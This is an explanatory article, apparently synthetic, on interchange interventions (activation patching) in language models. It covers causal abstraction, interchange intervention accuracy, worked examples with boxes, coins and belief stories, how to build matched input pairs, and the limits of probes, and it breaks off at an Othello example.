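# Swapping world-state variables between inputs to test what a sequence model uses

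## What it means to swap a state between two inputs

In an interchange intervention, or swap, an experimenter runs a neural network on two inputs, copies some of the numbers computed for one input into the run on the other, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers use swaps to test whether a language model or other sequence model relies on an internal record of the situation its input describes, such as what a box contains, which disc lies on a square of a game board, or what a character believes.

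A language model continues a text with likely next words. Given "Anna puts the key in the red box and leaves the room. The key is in the", a competent model continues with "red". If Anna uses the blue box instead, it continues with "blue". To swap the state, we run the red story again, but partway through the computation we replace the model's internal numbers at the second "key" with those it computed at the same point in the blue story. The input text still mentions only a red box. If the copied numbers hold the key's location and the rest of the computation depends on them, the output should be "blue". If it stays "red", the model may store the location elsewhere, or it may not need a stored location, for instance because it retrieves "red" from the first sentence only when predicting the next word.

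The location of the key is a *world-state variable*, a fact about the described situation that can take several values. The experimenter overwrites numbers in the *base run* (the red story) with numbers from the *source run* (the blue story). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines the result of a swap as the network's output for the base input when the chosen internal values are set to those they would have for the source input.

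Papers do not agree on the names.

| Term | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| interchange intervention, swap | activation patching, causal tracing, resample ablation |
| base run | destination, target, recipient, receiver, original |
| source run | donor, counterfactual |

The term "original" can mislead because some authors use it the other way round. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses it for the run that supplies the activations. "Causal tracing" also denotes a variant in which the experimenter adds random noise to the input, so *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises against the term. Many papers also call prompts "clean" and "corrupted". These labels mark which prompt elicits the behaviour under study, so a clean run can be the base in one experiment and the source in the next.

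### The vectors that a swap overwrites

A language model first cuts its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions at every token position. *Attention* brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on the vector at one position alone. Neither step replaces the vector that was there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector $h_\ell$ at a given position after layer $\ell$ is

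$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. Each token has its own stream, and only attention moves information between streams. The model computes its prediction of the next word from the final vector at the last token.

Every vector in this computation therefore has an address, which is its layer and token position. The simplest swap copies the vector at one address in the source run over the vector at the matching address in the base run. The model's weights don't change. As the computation continues, higher layers at that position add to the copied vector, and attention carries its contents to later positions. Everything at earlier positions or in lower layers is still what the base input produced.

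A swap is trivial at either end of the stack. Overwriting the vector for "red" before the first layer is the same as changing that word in the input. Overwriting the last token's vector after the last layer copies the finished prediction, so the output becomes "blue" regardless of how the model computed it. The informative swaps are in between, where the vectors already contain information from the context but the prediction is not yet final.

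### Readable and used

An easier way to look for a record of the key's location is to use a *probe*. The experimenter runs the model on many stories, collects the vectors at some address, and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict "red" or "blue" from the vector. If the classifier does well on new stories, the key's location can be read from those vectors, but the model's output may not depend on that information.

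Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. The right apparatus could perhaps recover the word from the ripples, yet nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Drawing on philosophical theories of representation, they say that an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model is able to get the feature wrong. A standard probe gives evidence only for the first condition.

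*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives several reasons a probe can succeed on a variable the model ignores. The classifier may have learned something that merely correlates with the variable, or it may be flexible enough to score well by exploiting noise. The information may also be present but unused by later layers. This last case is unsurprising because each layer adds to the vector in the residual stream, so a fact that was useful at layer 5 can remain readable at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it.

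Experiments have found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what swaps change. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects, using image patches as tokens. In the final layer, probes read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but swapping those tokens no longer affected the prediction. This is roughly what one would expect from the architecture, since little or no attention remains at that depth to carry their contents to other tokens. More surprisingly, swapping object tokens in the middle layers flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count there. Those tokens may pass along an intermediate signal that is not yet a count, but the swap alone isn't enough to establish this.

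*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined what a probe relies on, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a vector into many separate features. It sorted the features by whether the probe relied on them, the model's output was sensitive to them, or both. Removing the features that mattered to both flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of random features or features that only the probe relied on. So even a probe that reads a variable correctly may rely heavily on features that have little effect on what the model does.

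### Where the method came from

The idea of setting an internal value to what it would have been under another input comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their version, the input text corresponds to the drug, and the aspirin corresponds to a single neuron or attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step).

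They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio was about 13.1. How much of that rise runs through one neuron? To find out, they kept the nurse sentence as the input and set only that neuron to the value it takes in the man sentence. If $y$ is the ratio of "he" to "she", then

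$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse sentence, neuron set to its value in the man sentence})}{y(\text{nurse sentence})} - 1$$

averaged over many prompts. This is a swap, with the nurse sentence as base and the man sentence as source. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so medical researchers must estimate such quantities across groups of people. With a network, the experimenter can simply run both cases. In the small version of GPT-2, on a set of sentences about pronouns and occupations, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

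Vig and colleagues measured how much the output changed, but had no detailed account of what it should be. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) supplied one in *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, and gave the interchange intervention its name. They tested BERT, an early transformer in which attention runs both forwards and backwards, on natural language inference: given two sentences, decide whether the first entails the second. They built 2,678 sentence pairs by replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the reverse. Removing "not" from both sentences reverses the direction of entailment.

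A program of a few lines solves this task. It finds the relation between the two nouns, stores it in a variable, reverses it if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result. The hypothesis was that BERT stores this variable in one of its vectors. If so, swapping that vector between two examples should reverse BERT's prediction when their noun relations differ and leave it unchanged when they match.

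The output predicted after a swap can differ from the outputs of both original runs. In one example, the base has "not … trees" entailing "not … elms", and the source, which has no negation, has "pugs" entailing "dogs". The correct label for both is "entailment", but the base goes from a general noun to a specific one, while the source goes from specific to general. The swap should combine the source's noun relation with the base's negation, so the predicted output is "neutral". If the swap only carried over the source's answer, the output would be "entailment".

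Geiger and colleagues considered 36 addresses, 12 layers at each of three tokens. Trying every pair of examples at a single address takes about 7 million swaps, so they sampled from all 36 and then ran the full test at the most promising one, the third-layer vector at the replaced noun in the second sentence. They looked for sets of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. The largest set had 98 examples, and therefore 9,506 successful swaps, and others had 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had merely randomised BERT's output, the expected number of sets of any given size above 20 would have been less than one hundred-millionth. They also required each set to contain both noun relations, because a vector with no effect on BERT's output would pass every test in which the output is supposed to stay the same.

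However, the largest of these sets covers under 4% of the data and draws on a narrow range of nouns, so the experiment supports the program as a description of BERT only on certain families of examples. The search was not exhaustive, so larger sets may exist.

Their comparison of swaps with probes is clearer. A linear probe read the noun relation with 99% accuracy at the third layer and 100% accuracy at the eleventh layer of the same token. Probes at the two layers also scored nearly the same (72% and 71%) on a control task with random labels, which measures how much a probe can memorise. Although the probe results were so similar, the researchers found no set of examples at the eleventh layer on which the swaps behaved as the program predicts.

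### A pair, a cut and a prediction

Every experiment of this kind needs a pair of inputs, a place to cut into the computation, and a predicted output.

The choice of the two inputs determines which variable the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations on that prompt reflect many facts, including that the text is in English, that it concerns a landmark, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting some activations to zero disturbs the output if they matter for any of these facts. Copying them from "The Louvre is in" instead changes only the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the prompt changes only the language. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations rather than copying them from a second input.

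The swap can replace as much as the whole residual stream at one token or as little as a single neuron. The whole vector carries every fact on which the two runs differ at that point, so when more is swapped, it matters more that the two inputs differ only in the variable being tested.

The prediction has to be a specific output, since almost any large disturbance changes the output somehow. In the key story the prediction is "blue", and the experiment's score is the share of pairs on which the swapped model gives the predicted answer. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the output after a swap typically falls between those of the two undisturbed runs, so many experimenters track the probabilities of "red" and "blue" as well as the top answer. An unchanged output is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives the usual reading, that the relevant information was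 encoded elsewhere, but a second copy would also leave the output unchanged.

The prediction must also specify which output to measure. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an exploratory swap in Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Swapping the full state at layer 20 strongly controlled which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

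## How a swap tests a causal model of the task

An experimenter needs a hypothesis about how the network solves the task to predict what a swap should do. The hypothesis is written as a *high-level causal model*, a small program with named variables. Each variable has a set of possible values and a rule for computing its value from other variables. The experimenter can intervene on the program by fixing one variable at a chosen value and running the other rules as usual.

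Suppose five boxes, numbered 0 to 4, stand in a circle. A coin starts in one of them, someone moves it forward by some number of boxes, and a language model has to complete "The coin is now in box". One causal model of this task takes the start and the move from the text and computes

$$\text{final} = (\text{start} + \text{move}) \bmod 5$$

where "mod 5" means that box 0 comes after box 4. The program's output is the final box. In the base story the coin starts in box 0 and moves by 1, so the answer is 1. In the source story it starts in box 2 and moves by 2, so the answer is 4.

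A swap on the causal model keeps the base story, sets one variable to its value in the source story, and recomputes everything that depends on that variable.

| Variable copied from the source | Calculation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| start | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| move | 0 + 2 | 2 |
| final | 4 | 4 |
| none, or the swap has no effect | 0 + 1 | 1 |

Each hypothesis about what the copied activations hold therefore predicts a different answer. The remaining answer, box 0, would suggest that the swap disturbed the computation in a way none of these hypotheses describes.

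The result is ambiguous because the answer would also be 4 if the copied activations held both the start and the move, which together determine the final box. Every pair of stories has this ambiguity, so the experimenter would have to copy smaller parts of the activations and see whether the start or the move transfers alone.

### Matching the program to the network

The network has no variable labelled "start", so the experimenter has to propose which activations play that role. This proposal is called the *alignment*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it in two parts. The first sorts the network's activations into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the causal model, plus a remainder that the causal model ignores. The second maps the numbers in each group to values of that group's variable.

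The experimenter gets this map by running the network and the program on the same input and labeling the network's activations with the program's values, so nobody has to write it by hand. For example, whatever activations the "start" group has during the source story count as start = 2.

The labelling can fail. If the group contained the same numbers for "start 2, move 2" as for "start 3, move 1", it could not stand for the start, because the same numbers would have to mean both 2 and 3. It could still stand for the final box, which is 4 in both stories.

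The group can also be at different tokens in different inputs. In a multiple-choice question, the position of the correct option's token depends on the question's length. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore lets an alignment specify the token separately for each input.

Now write $b$ for the base input, $s$ for the source input, $Z$ for a variable of the causal model, and $A$ for the activations aligned with it. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, call the two operations the abstract swap and the neural swap. With $H$ for the causal model and $N$ for the network, the alignment passes the test on this pair if

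$$\underbrace{N\big(b;\ A \leftarrow A(s)\big)}_{\text{neural swap}} \;=\; \underbrace{H\big(b;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s)\big)}_{\text{abstract swap}}$$

$A(s)$ is what the network computes at $A$ for the source input, and $Z(s)$ is the value of $Z$ for that input. For a language model, agreement usually means that the top-ranked next token is the predicted answer.

This test is based on a general relation called *causal abstraction*. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if it simplifies the network and stays correct when someone intervenes on the computation. This means that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the program's terms gives the same state as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the program.

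Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for which this holds. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The program has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for the second, and each aligns with four neurons in the first hidden layer. With three shapes in four places, there are 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of one variable, and 531,441 for a swap of both variables from separate sources. The network and the program give the same output for all of them.

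A language model accepts too many inputs for an exhaustive check like this. Nobody designed its weights to fit a program, so perfect agreement would also be surprising. Experimenters instead measure how often the two swaps give the same result.

### Counting agreements

The share of tested pairs on which the two swaps agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). For a set $D$ of base–source pairs,

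$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, N\big(b;\ A \leftarrow A(s)\big) = H\big(b;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s)\big) \Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. If every base is paired with itself, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

Here is a calculation for the hypothesis that some group of activations holds the coin's start. The network outputs in this table are invented.

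| Base (start, move) | Source (start, move) | Answer with no swap | Predicted after swapping start | Output after the swap (invented) | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 1, 2 | 4, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3, 1 | 0, 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1, 4 | 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 2, 1 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
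| 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The outputs agree on six of the eight pairs, so the IIA is 75%. If the swap had scrambled the answer, making all five boxes equally likely, the expected score would be 20%. If the swap had done nothing, the score would be 25%, because the last two pairs have the same start in both stories and the prediction for them is "no change".

Without those two pairs, the network agrees on four of six, or 67%, and a swap with no effect would score zero. Random guessing would get at least four of the six right about 1.7% of the time. In the failure with base (0, 2), the network output the source's final box, and in the failure with base (1, 4), the swap did not change its answer.

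The rate for a swap with no effect can be much higher than one might guess from the number of possible answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example in which the base question asks for the colour of coconuts and lists four colours under the labels X, C, P and A. Brown comes second, so the answer is C. The source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its correct option is the fourth. The answer to the base question should become A, its fourth label, if the copied activations hold the *position* of the correct option, and D if they hold the answer's label.

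In the benchmark version of this task, some pairs change the position of the correct option, some change the labels, and some change both. When only the labels change, the position hypothesis predicts the base's original answer, so a swap with no effect matches the prediction on about a third of the pairs. As a control, Muratore and Mathis swapped randomly chosen directions of the activations and scored 33% in all three models they tried.

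Mueller and colleagues swapped the whole vector in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and scored 77% for position at the best layer and 44% on average across layers. The average is weak evidence because it is only 11 points above the 33% floor, but the best layer's score is well above that floor.

An arithmetic task from the same benchmark has two floors that are far apart. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and the variable is whether there is a carry. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the swap should remove the carry, so the answer should fall from 42 to 32.

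In half of the pairs, the carry differs between base and source by design. Mueller and colleagues drew the other half at random, and the carry differs in about half of those. A swap with no effect should therefore score about 25%, the share of pairs in which the carry is the same, and Muratore and Mathis's random control scored 26%. A swap that set the carry at random would score about 50%, since there are only two candidate sums.

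The best score for Gemma-2 2B at any layer was 44%, which is above the no-effect rate but no better than guessing the carry at random. Meta's Llama-3.1 8B reached 65%. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as at chance and see only faint signs of success in the Llama results. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that the tested methods can't isolate.

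All of these benchmark scores exclude pairs where the model answers the base or source question incorrectly. This makes failures easier to interpret, because a mistake on either question can no longer cause a disagreement, but it limits the result to inputs the model answers correctly.

Muratore and Mathis also tested swaps on grade-school science questions, including ones the model answered wrong. They predicted that, after the swap, the model would give its own original answer to the source question. It did so on 94.8% of 589 pairs, and on 85.9% of the 111 pairs where the source answer was wrong. So the swap can transfer an error, which bears on Millière and Buckner's condition that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. However, Muratore and Mathis copied activations at the last token, and these may contain only the option the model has already chosen and no fact about the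 question's subject.

### Several variables from different sources

A causal model also predicts what happens when an experimenter copies one variable from one source and another variable from a second source. For variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ and sources $s_1$ and $s_2$, the abstract swap is

$$H\big(b;\ Z_1 \leftarrow Z_1(s_1),\ Z_2 \leftarrow Z_2(s_2)\big)$$

The neural swap does the same with the two groups of activations, which must not overlap.

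With the same base story (start 0, move 1), we can copy the start from one story (start 2, move 2) and the move from another (start 4, move 3). The predicted answer is 2 + 3, which wraps around to box 0. Neither source story has that answer (theirs are 4 and 2), and copying only the start or only the move would give 3. To output 0, the network must therefore receive both copied values intact and combine them.

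The combined swap is a stronger test than swapping the start and the move separately. Both single swaps could succeed even if the two groups of activations interfered with each other, for instance because the activations for the move also contained traces of the start. In that case, the combined swap would tend to fail.

The source run can itself contain a swap, a setup Geiger and colleagues call a recursive interchange intervention. An experimenter could change the start in the source story's run from 2 to 1, which should change its final box from 4 to 3, and then copy only the final-box activations into the base run. The base run's answer should then be 3. If it were 4 instead, the start would not be affecting those activations in the way the program requires, even if they did carry the final box.

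### Scores that give partial credit

IIA treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. The general definition from Geiger and colleagues lets the experimenter choose how to measure the similarity between the network's result and the program's, how often to sample each intervention, and how to summarise the similarities. IIA sets the similarity to 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, then takes the average. An experimenter concerned about the worst case could use the largest discrepancy instead, and the invented table above would then count as a failure.

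Mueller and colleagues use a graded score for one of their tasks, in which GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found four attention heads that make the repeated name, "John", less likely. These heads carry two signals, the name's identity and its position, so swapping only one may shift the model's preference without reversing it.

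The causal model for this task therefore predicts a number, the difference $\Delta$ between the logits of "Mary" and "John". A logit is the raw score that a language model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The predicted difference is a linear function of the two signals, and a signal counts in reverse if it does not match the base sentence. The score is the mean squared error

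$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \big(\Delta_N(b,s) - \Delta_H(b,s)\big)^2$$

where $\Delta_N$ is the difference in the network after the neural swap and $\Delta_H$ is the one the causal model predicts. Lower is better.

The published errors run from about 2.1 to 2.8, or a typical miss of 1.4 to 1.7 logits. A miss of 1.5 logits changes the ratio between the two names' probabilities by a factor of about 4.5, so these predictions are rather rough. The error also has no fixed chance level, unlike accuracy on a choice between five boxes, so it is mainly useful for comparing alignments on the same task. The researchers fitted the linear function to measurements of GPT-2 itself. A good score therefore supports the way the causal model combines the two signals, but not the sizes of the effects, which came from those measurements.

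### What a high score leaves open

Chang and colleagues state that high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs the experimenter evaluated, but does not by itself establish that the program is an exact abstraction of the network.

An experiment by Muratore and Mathis shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. In Gemma-2 2B, they found directions in the activations that carried the position of the correct option from one multiple-choice question to another, with an IIA of about 91%. They then changed the option labels and reused the same directions. With lower-case letters in both questions, the swap worked on every pair. But when the base question used digits as labels, the answer followed the source on only 45% to 49% of pairs, although the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The model evidently relies on something besides these directions when the labels are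 digits.

Even a test of every possible pair of inputs would cover only activations that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) distinguishes two relations between a network and a program. A *constructive abstraction* requires them to agree for every setting of the aligned activations, including settings that no input produces. An *interchange abstraction* requires agreement only for settings that come from real inputs, though different variables may take theirs from different inputs. Measured IIA is evidence for interchange abstraction, which is the weaker relation.

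In the coin task, one fixed wording has 25 possible stories, so any one address can hold at most 25 different vectors, in a space that often has thousands of dimensions. An interchange abstraction does not cover a vector halfway between two of them or the result of adding a steering direction.

Lorenz and Tull's example of constructive abstraction helps show why the gap matters. Ninety-nine people vote on a petition, and a high-level model replaces their individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33. The petition passes if the totals add up to more than 49. The high-level model gives the correct result for every possible pattern of votes.

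Now suppose that each group votes as a block in every observable case. Swapping a group's votes between cases then tests only group totals of 0 and 33. A rival program, on which the petition passes if at least two groups have a majority in favour, would give the right result on every such swap, because one block gives 33 votes and two give 66. But if 17 people in each of two groups voted yes and everyone else voted no, the petition would fail with 34 votes, while the rival program would wrongly predict that it passes.

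Sometimes no swap can distinguish two programs, because they predict the same output for every pair of inputs. Muratore and Mathis point out that the causal model enters the IIA formula only through its output after the swap, not through its variables, rules or internal structure.

Suppose someone thinks that the language model solves the coin task by moving the coin one box at a time. On this account there should be a variable for the box the coin is in after the first step. Write $\text{start}_s$ for the source's start and $\text{move}_b$ for the base's move, both moves being at least 1. If the experimenter copies the box after the first step from the source, the base still has $\text{move}_b - 1$ steps to go, so the predicted answer is

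$$(\text{start}_s + 1) + (\text{move}_b - 1) = \text{start}_s + \text{move}_b \pmod 5$$

This is exactly the prediction for copying the start. An IIA of 100% would be equally consistent with a network that steps through the boxes, one that stores the start and adds the move in one operation, and one that looks up the answer in a table of 25 entries. The swaps would support the claim that the copied activations determine which starting position the network uses, but they wouldn't show how it gets from there to the answer.

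Muratore and Mathis drop the program altogether. They specify only the possible answers and a rule for which of them should follow a swap, and take the rest from the model's own outputs. With the same amount of data and training, their method located variables about as well as the standard method, which takes its predicted answers from a full causal model.

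## Building pairs of inputs that differ in one state variable

The surest way to test one state variable is to use two inputs that differ in that variable and agree on all the others. A small edit to the wording can change much of the described situation or none of it, so comparing the wording is not enough to find such a pair.

Suppose a story puts the apple in Box 1 and the book in Box 2, leaves Box 3 empty, and ends with "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3". Box 1 is then empty, Box 2 holds the book, and Box 3 holds the apple. If the last sentence says "Box 2" instead of "Box 1", the apple stays in Box 1, Box 2 is empty, and Box 3 holds the book. Changing that one number changes the final contents of all three boxes.

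Other edits don't change the final state. If Anna puts the key in the blue box and then moves it to the red one, replacing "blue" with "green" doesn't affect where the key ends up. Changing a single variable also sometimes takes several edits. In "The apple is in Box 1. Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3", getting a pear into Box 3 instead means replacing "apple" twice.

The number of state variables that differ between two inputs depends on how the experimenter defines the variables. Moving an apple from Box 1 to Box 2 changes one variable if each variable is an object's location, but two if each variable is a box's contents. The experimenter therefore has to define the variables before building the pairs.

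### From a simulator to a set of pairs

Researchers usually generate the texts with a program that encodes the rules of the described world. For *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) wrote one that produces the boxes data set, which several later swap experiments adapted. Their world has seven boxes and 100 everyday nouns, such as "book" and "brain". A box can hold up to three objects and holds two on average at the start. Each scenario begins with random contents and continues with 12 random operations, which put an object into a box, remove it, or move it to another box. The program tracks the contents and picks only operations that are possible at that point. It generates a question about each box's contents at the start and after every operation, for a total of 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

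Kim and Schuster wanted to know whether language models can track objects at all, so their data set has single questions rather than pairs. An experimenter who wants pairs can build them like this:

1. Write a simulator that stores the state, applies each operation, and rejects impossible ones.
2. Generate a base story and compute its final state.
3. Edit the story to make a source, and run the simulator again.
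4. Compare the two final states, and keep the pair if exactly one variable differs.
5. Check that the texts have the same number of tokens, with matching tokens at matching positions.
6. Balance the values, so that each appears equally often in the base and in the source.
7. Run the model on both texts without a swap, and keep the pairs it answers correctly.

Editing the base story is much more efficient than generating two stories independently and hoping they differ in only one variable. If each of seven boxes holds one of 100 objects, with no repeats, two random states differ in exactly one box about once in 120 billion draws. Mueller and colleagues also warn that naive sampling of source inputs can under-represent or miss the cases that distinguish two variables. If the experimenter plans to copy activations from the middle of a story, the comparison in step 4 should use the states at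 that point, because the final states may agree where the earlier ones differed.

A swap copies between matching token positions, so the two stories need to line up token by token. If one object's name is a single token and the other's is three, every later token in the second story shifts by two positions. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, avoided this by using only objects with single-token names. They also dropped the operations and wrote the stories in the form "The apple is in Box F" and the question in the form "Box F contains the". If both had the same word order, a model could find the matching text and copy whatever came next.

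An older data set about beakers shows why the values need balancing. Its texts describe seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain. Earlier researchers had trained a probe that read the beakers' states from language models' activations with about 75% accuracy. When Kim and Schuster reanalysed the data, they found that 62.7% of the probed states were the same as at the start. They also found that 32.4% were "empty", which a reader can often infer from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what was in it. Allowing for overlap, these easy cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right on 86.8% of them and on 3.1% of the rest. If swap pairs came from such a data set, a swap that pushed every answer towards "empty" would be right about a third of the time.

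Kim and Schuster designed their boxes task to keep models from relying on shortcuts. The basic version has no operation that makes everything said before it irrelevant, as draining does. The contents are random, so a model cannot rely on knowing where things are usually kept, such as eggs in a bowl. Scenarios that start with the same number of objects in each box all go into the training data or all into the test data, so a model cannot succeed by putting new nouns into a layout it has memorised. Two stories that differ only in which object a box holds have the same layout, so they belong on the same side of the split. This matters when an experimenter uses some pairs to find the activations to swap and others to test them.

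### What the filter for correct answers removes

The filter in the last step changes what the remaining pairs represent. Suppose a model ignores all operations and repeats what each box held at the start. Kim and Schuster found roughly this behaviour in GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 models. If the two stories start out the same and differ only because of an operation on the box in question, such a model gives the same answer to both. At least one answer is wrong, so the filter drops the pair. But if the stories differ in the initial contents of a box that no operation touches, the model gets both right and the filter keeps the pair. The model would then appear to track the boxes perfectly on the surviving pairs.

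One safeguard is to report how many pairs the filter removed for each number of operations on the box in question. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) splits accuracy by number of operations because a model can answer by copying from the initial description when there are none.

The filter can also remove many pairs, because the model must answer correctly on both stories. Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, answered 66% of the simplified box questions correctly in the experiments by Prakash and colleagues. If its errors on the two stories were independent, about 44% of pairs would remain.

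Images can be a more extreme case. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, such as how many legs the animal has, but the edit changes the answer, for instance by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text, counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. The filter, which keeps only pairs where the model gets both answers right, would have left at most six pairs and removed the failures the researchers wanted to explain. They kept all 197 and measured how far a swap moved the model's preference between the two counts, which doesn't require the model to have been right.

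### Swaps that succeed on almost any pair

Even a perfectly matched pair can give a meaningless result if the experimenter copies a vector near the model's first or last layers. In the key story, copying the vector at "blue" over the one at "red" in the first few layers amounts to editing the text. The answer would change in the same way whether the model keeps a record of the key's location or only searches the text for a colour when it reaches the question.

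Copying the last token's vector in the last few layers carries over only the finished answer. We would expect a score near 100% in either of these places from any model that can do the task.

To keep the swap from amounting to an edit of the text, the experimenter can copy the vector at a token that is the same word in both stories, such as the second "key" in the opening example. Before the first layer, the word's vector is the same in both runs, so swapping it does nothing. Any effect of a swap at a later layer must therefore come from what the model has added from the context.

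*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to CausalToM, its data set of short stories about what characters believe. In one base story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The source story has the same two events in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the vector at "beer" in the base story with the one at "beer" in the source, and did the same for "coffee". Each vector comes from the same word as the one it replaces, so the swap doesn't change any information about the word's identity. But the vectors may also contain context, such as which drink came first, and the swap would reverse that.

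An experimenter can avoid merely carrying over a finished answer by choosing a pair whose predicted output matches neither run's answer. In another CausalToM experiment, the base is the story above, with a question about what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer is "coffee". In the source, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with something else, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The experimenter copies the vector at the last token from the source run into the base run.

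| What the model uses from the copied vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| the answer word | tea |
| the answer's place in the order of mention (first) | beer |
| nothing | coffee |

"Beer" is not the answer to either story as written. The model can output it only if the swap brings in the place in the order from the source story and the model combines it with the base story's drink in that place. The five-box example has the same property, since copying the coin's starting position gives an answer that neither story has.

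A pair that differs in only one variable can never have this property. Let $H$ be the causal model, $b$ the base, $s$ the source and $Z$ the one fact on which the two stories differ. Setting $Z$ to its source value in the base then makes the base's situation identical to the source's, so

$$H\big(b;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s)\big) = H(s)$$

and the predicted answer is always the source's own. For the prediction to match neither run, the stories have to differ in at least two variables that affect the answer. This gives up some of the control that step 4 was meant to provide. A pair with a single difference limits what a whole copied vector can bring along, while a pair with two or more differences, if chosen well, lets the answer reveal which of them the vector brought. A thorough experiment would use both.

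A prediction that matches neither run does not rule out a text edit, however. In the coin story, copying the vector at the word for the starting box in the lowest layers also gives the predicted answer, because the base now effectively has a different start. So it is worth computing one more answer, the one to the base story with the word at the copied position replaced by the source's word. Call this edited story $b'$ and the predicted answer $\hat{y}$. The pair avoids both traps if

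$$\hat{y} \notin \{H(b),\ H(s),\ H(b')\}$$

The CausalToM pair passes this check. Both prompts end in the same token, so $b'$ is the base story and its answer is still "coffee".

### When the rules do not allow a single difference

In some worlds, one fact cannot change alone. The board game Othello is a good example, and researchers have trained sequence models on lists of its moves. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, one playing black and the other white. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. No disc ever leaves the board. The game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so after $n$ moves

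$$\text{occupied squares} = 4 + n$$

Two games with the same number of moves have the same number of discs, so if a square is occupied in one game and empty in the other, the reverse must be true of some other square. A pair of equal length therefore cannot differ only in whether one square is occupied. Making one game a move longer doesn't help much, because the token positions no longer match and it is the other player's turn.

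The colour of a disc can differ alone. Name the columns a to h from left to right and the rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game begins with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on e4 and d5, and Black moves first. Here are two legal games in which White makes the same two moves in a different order:

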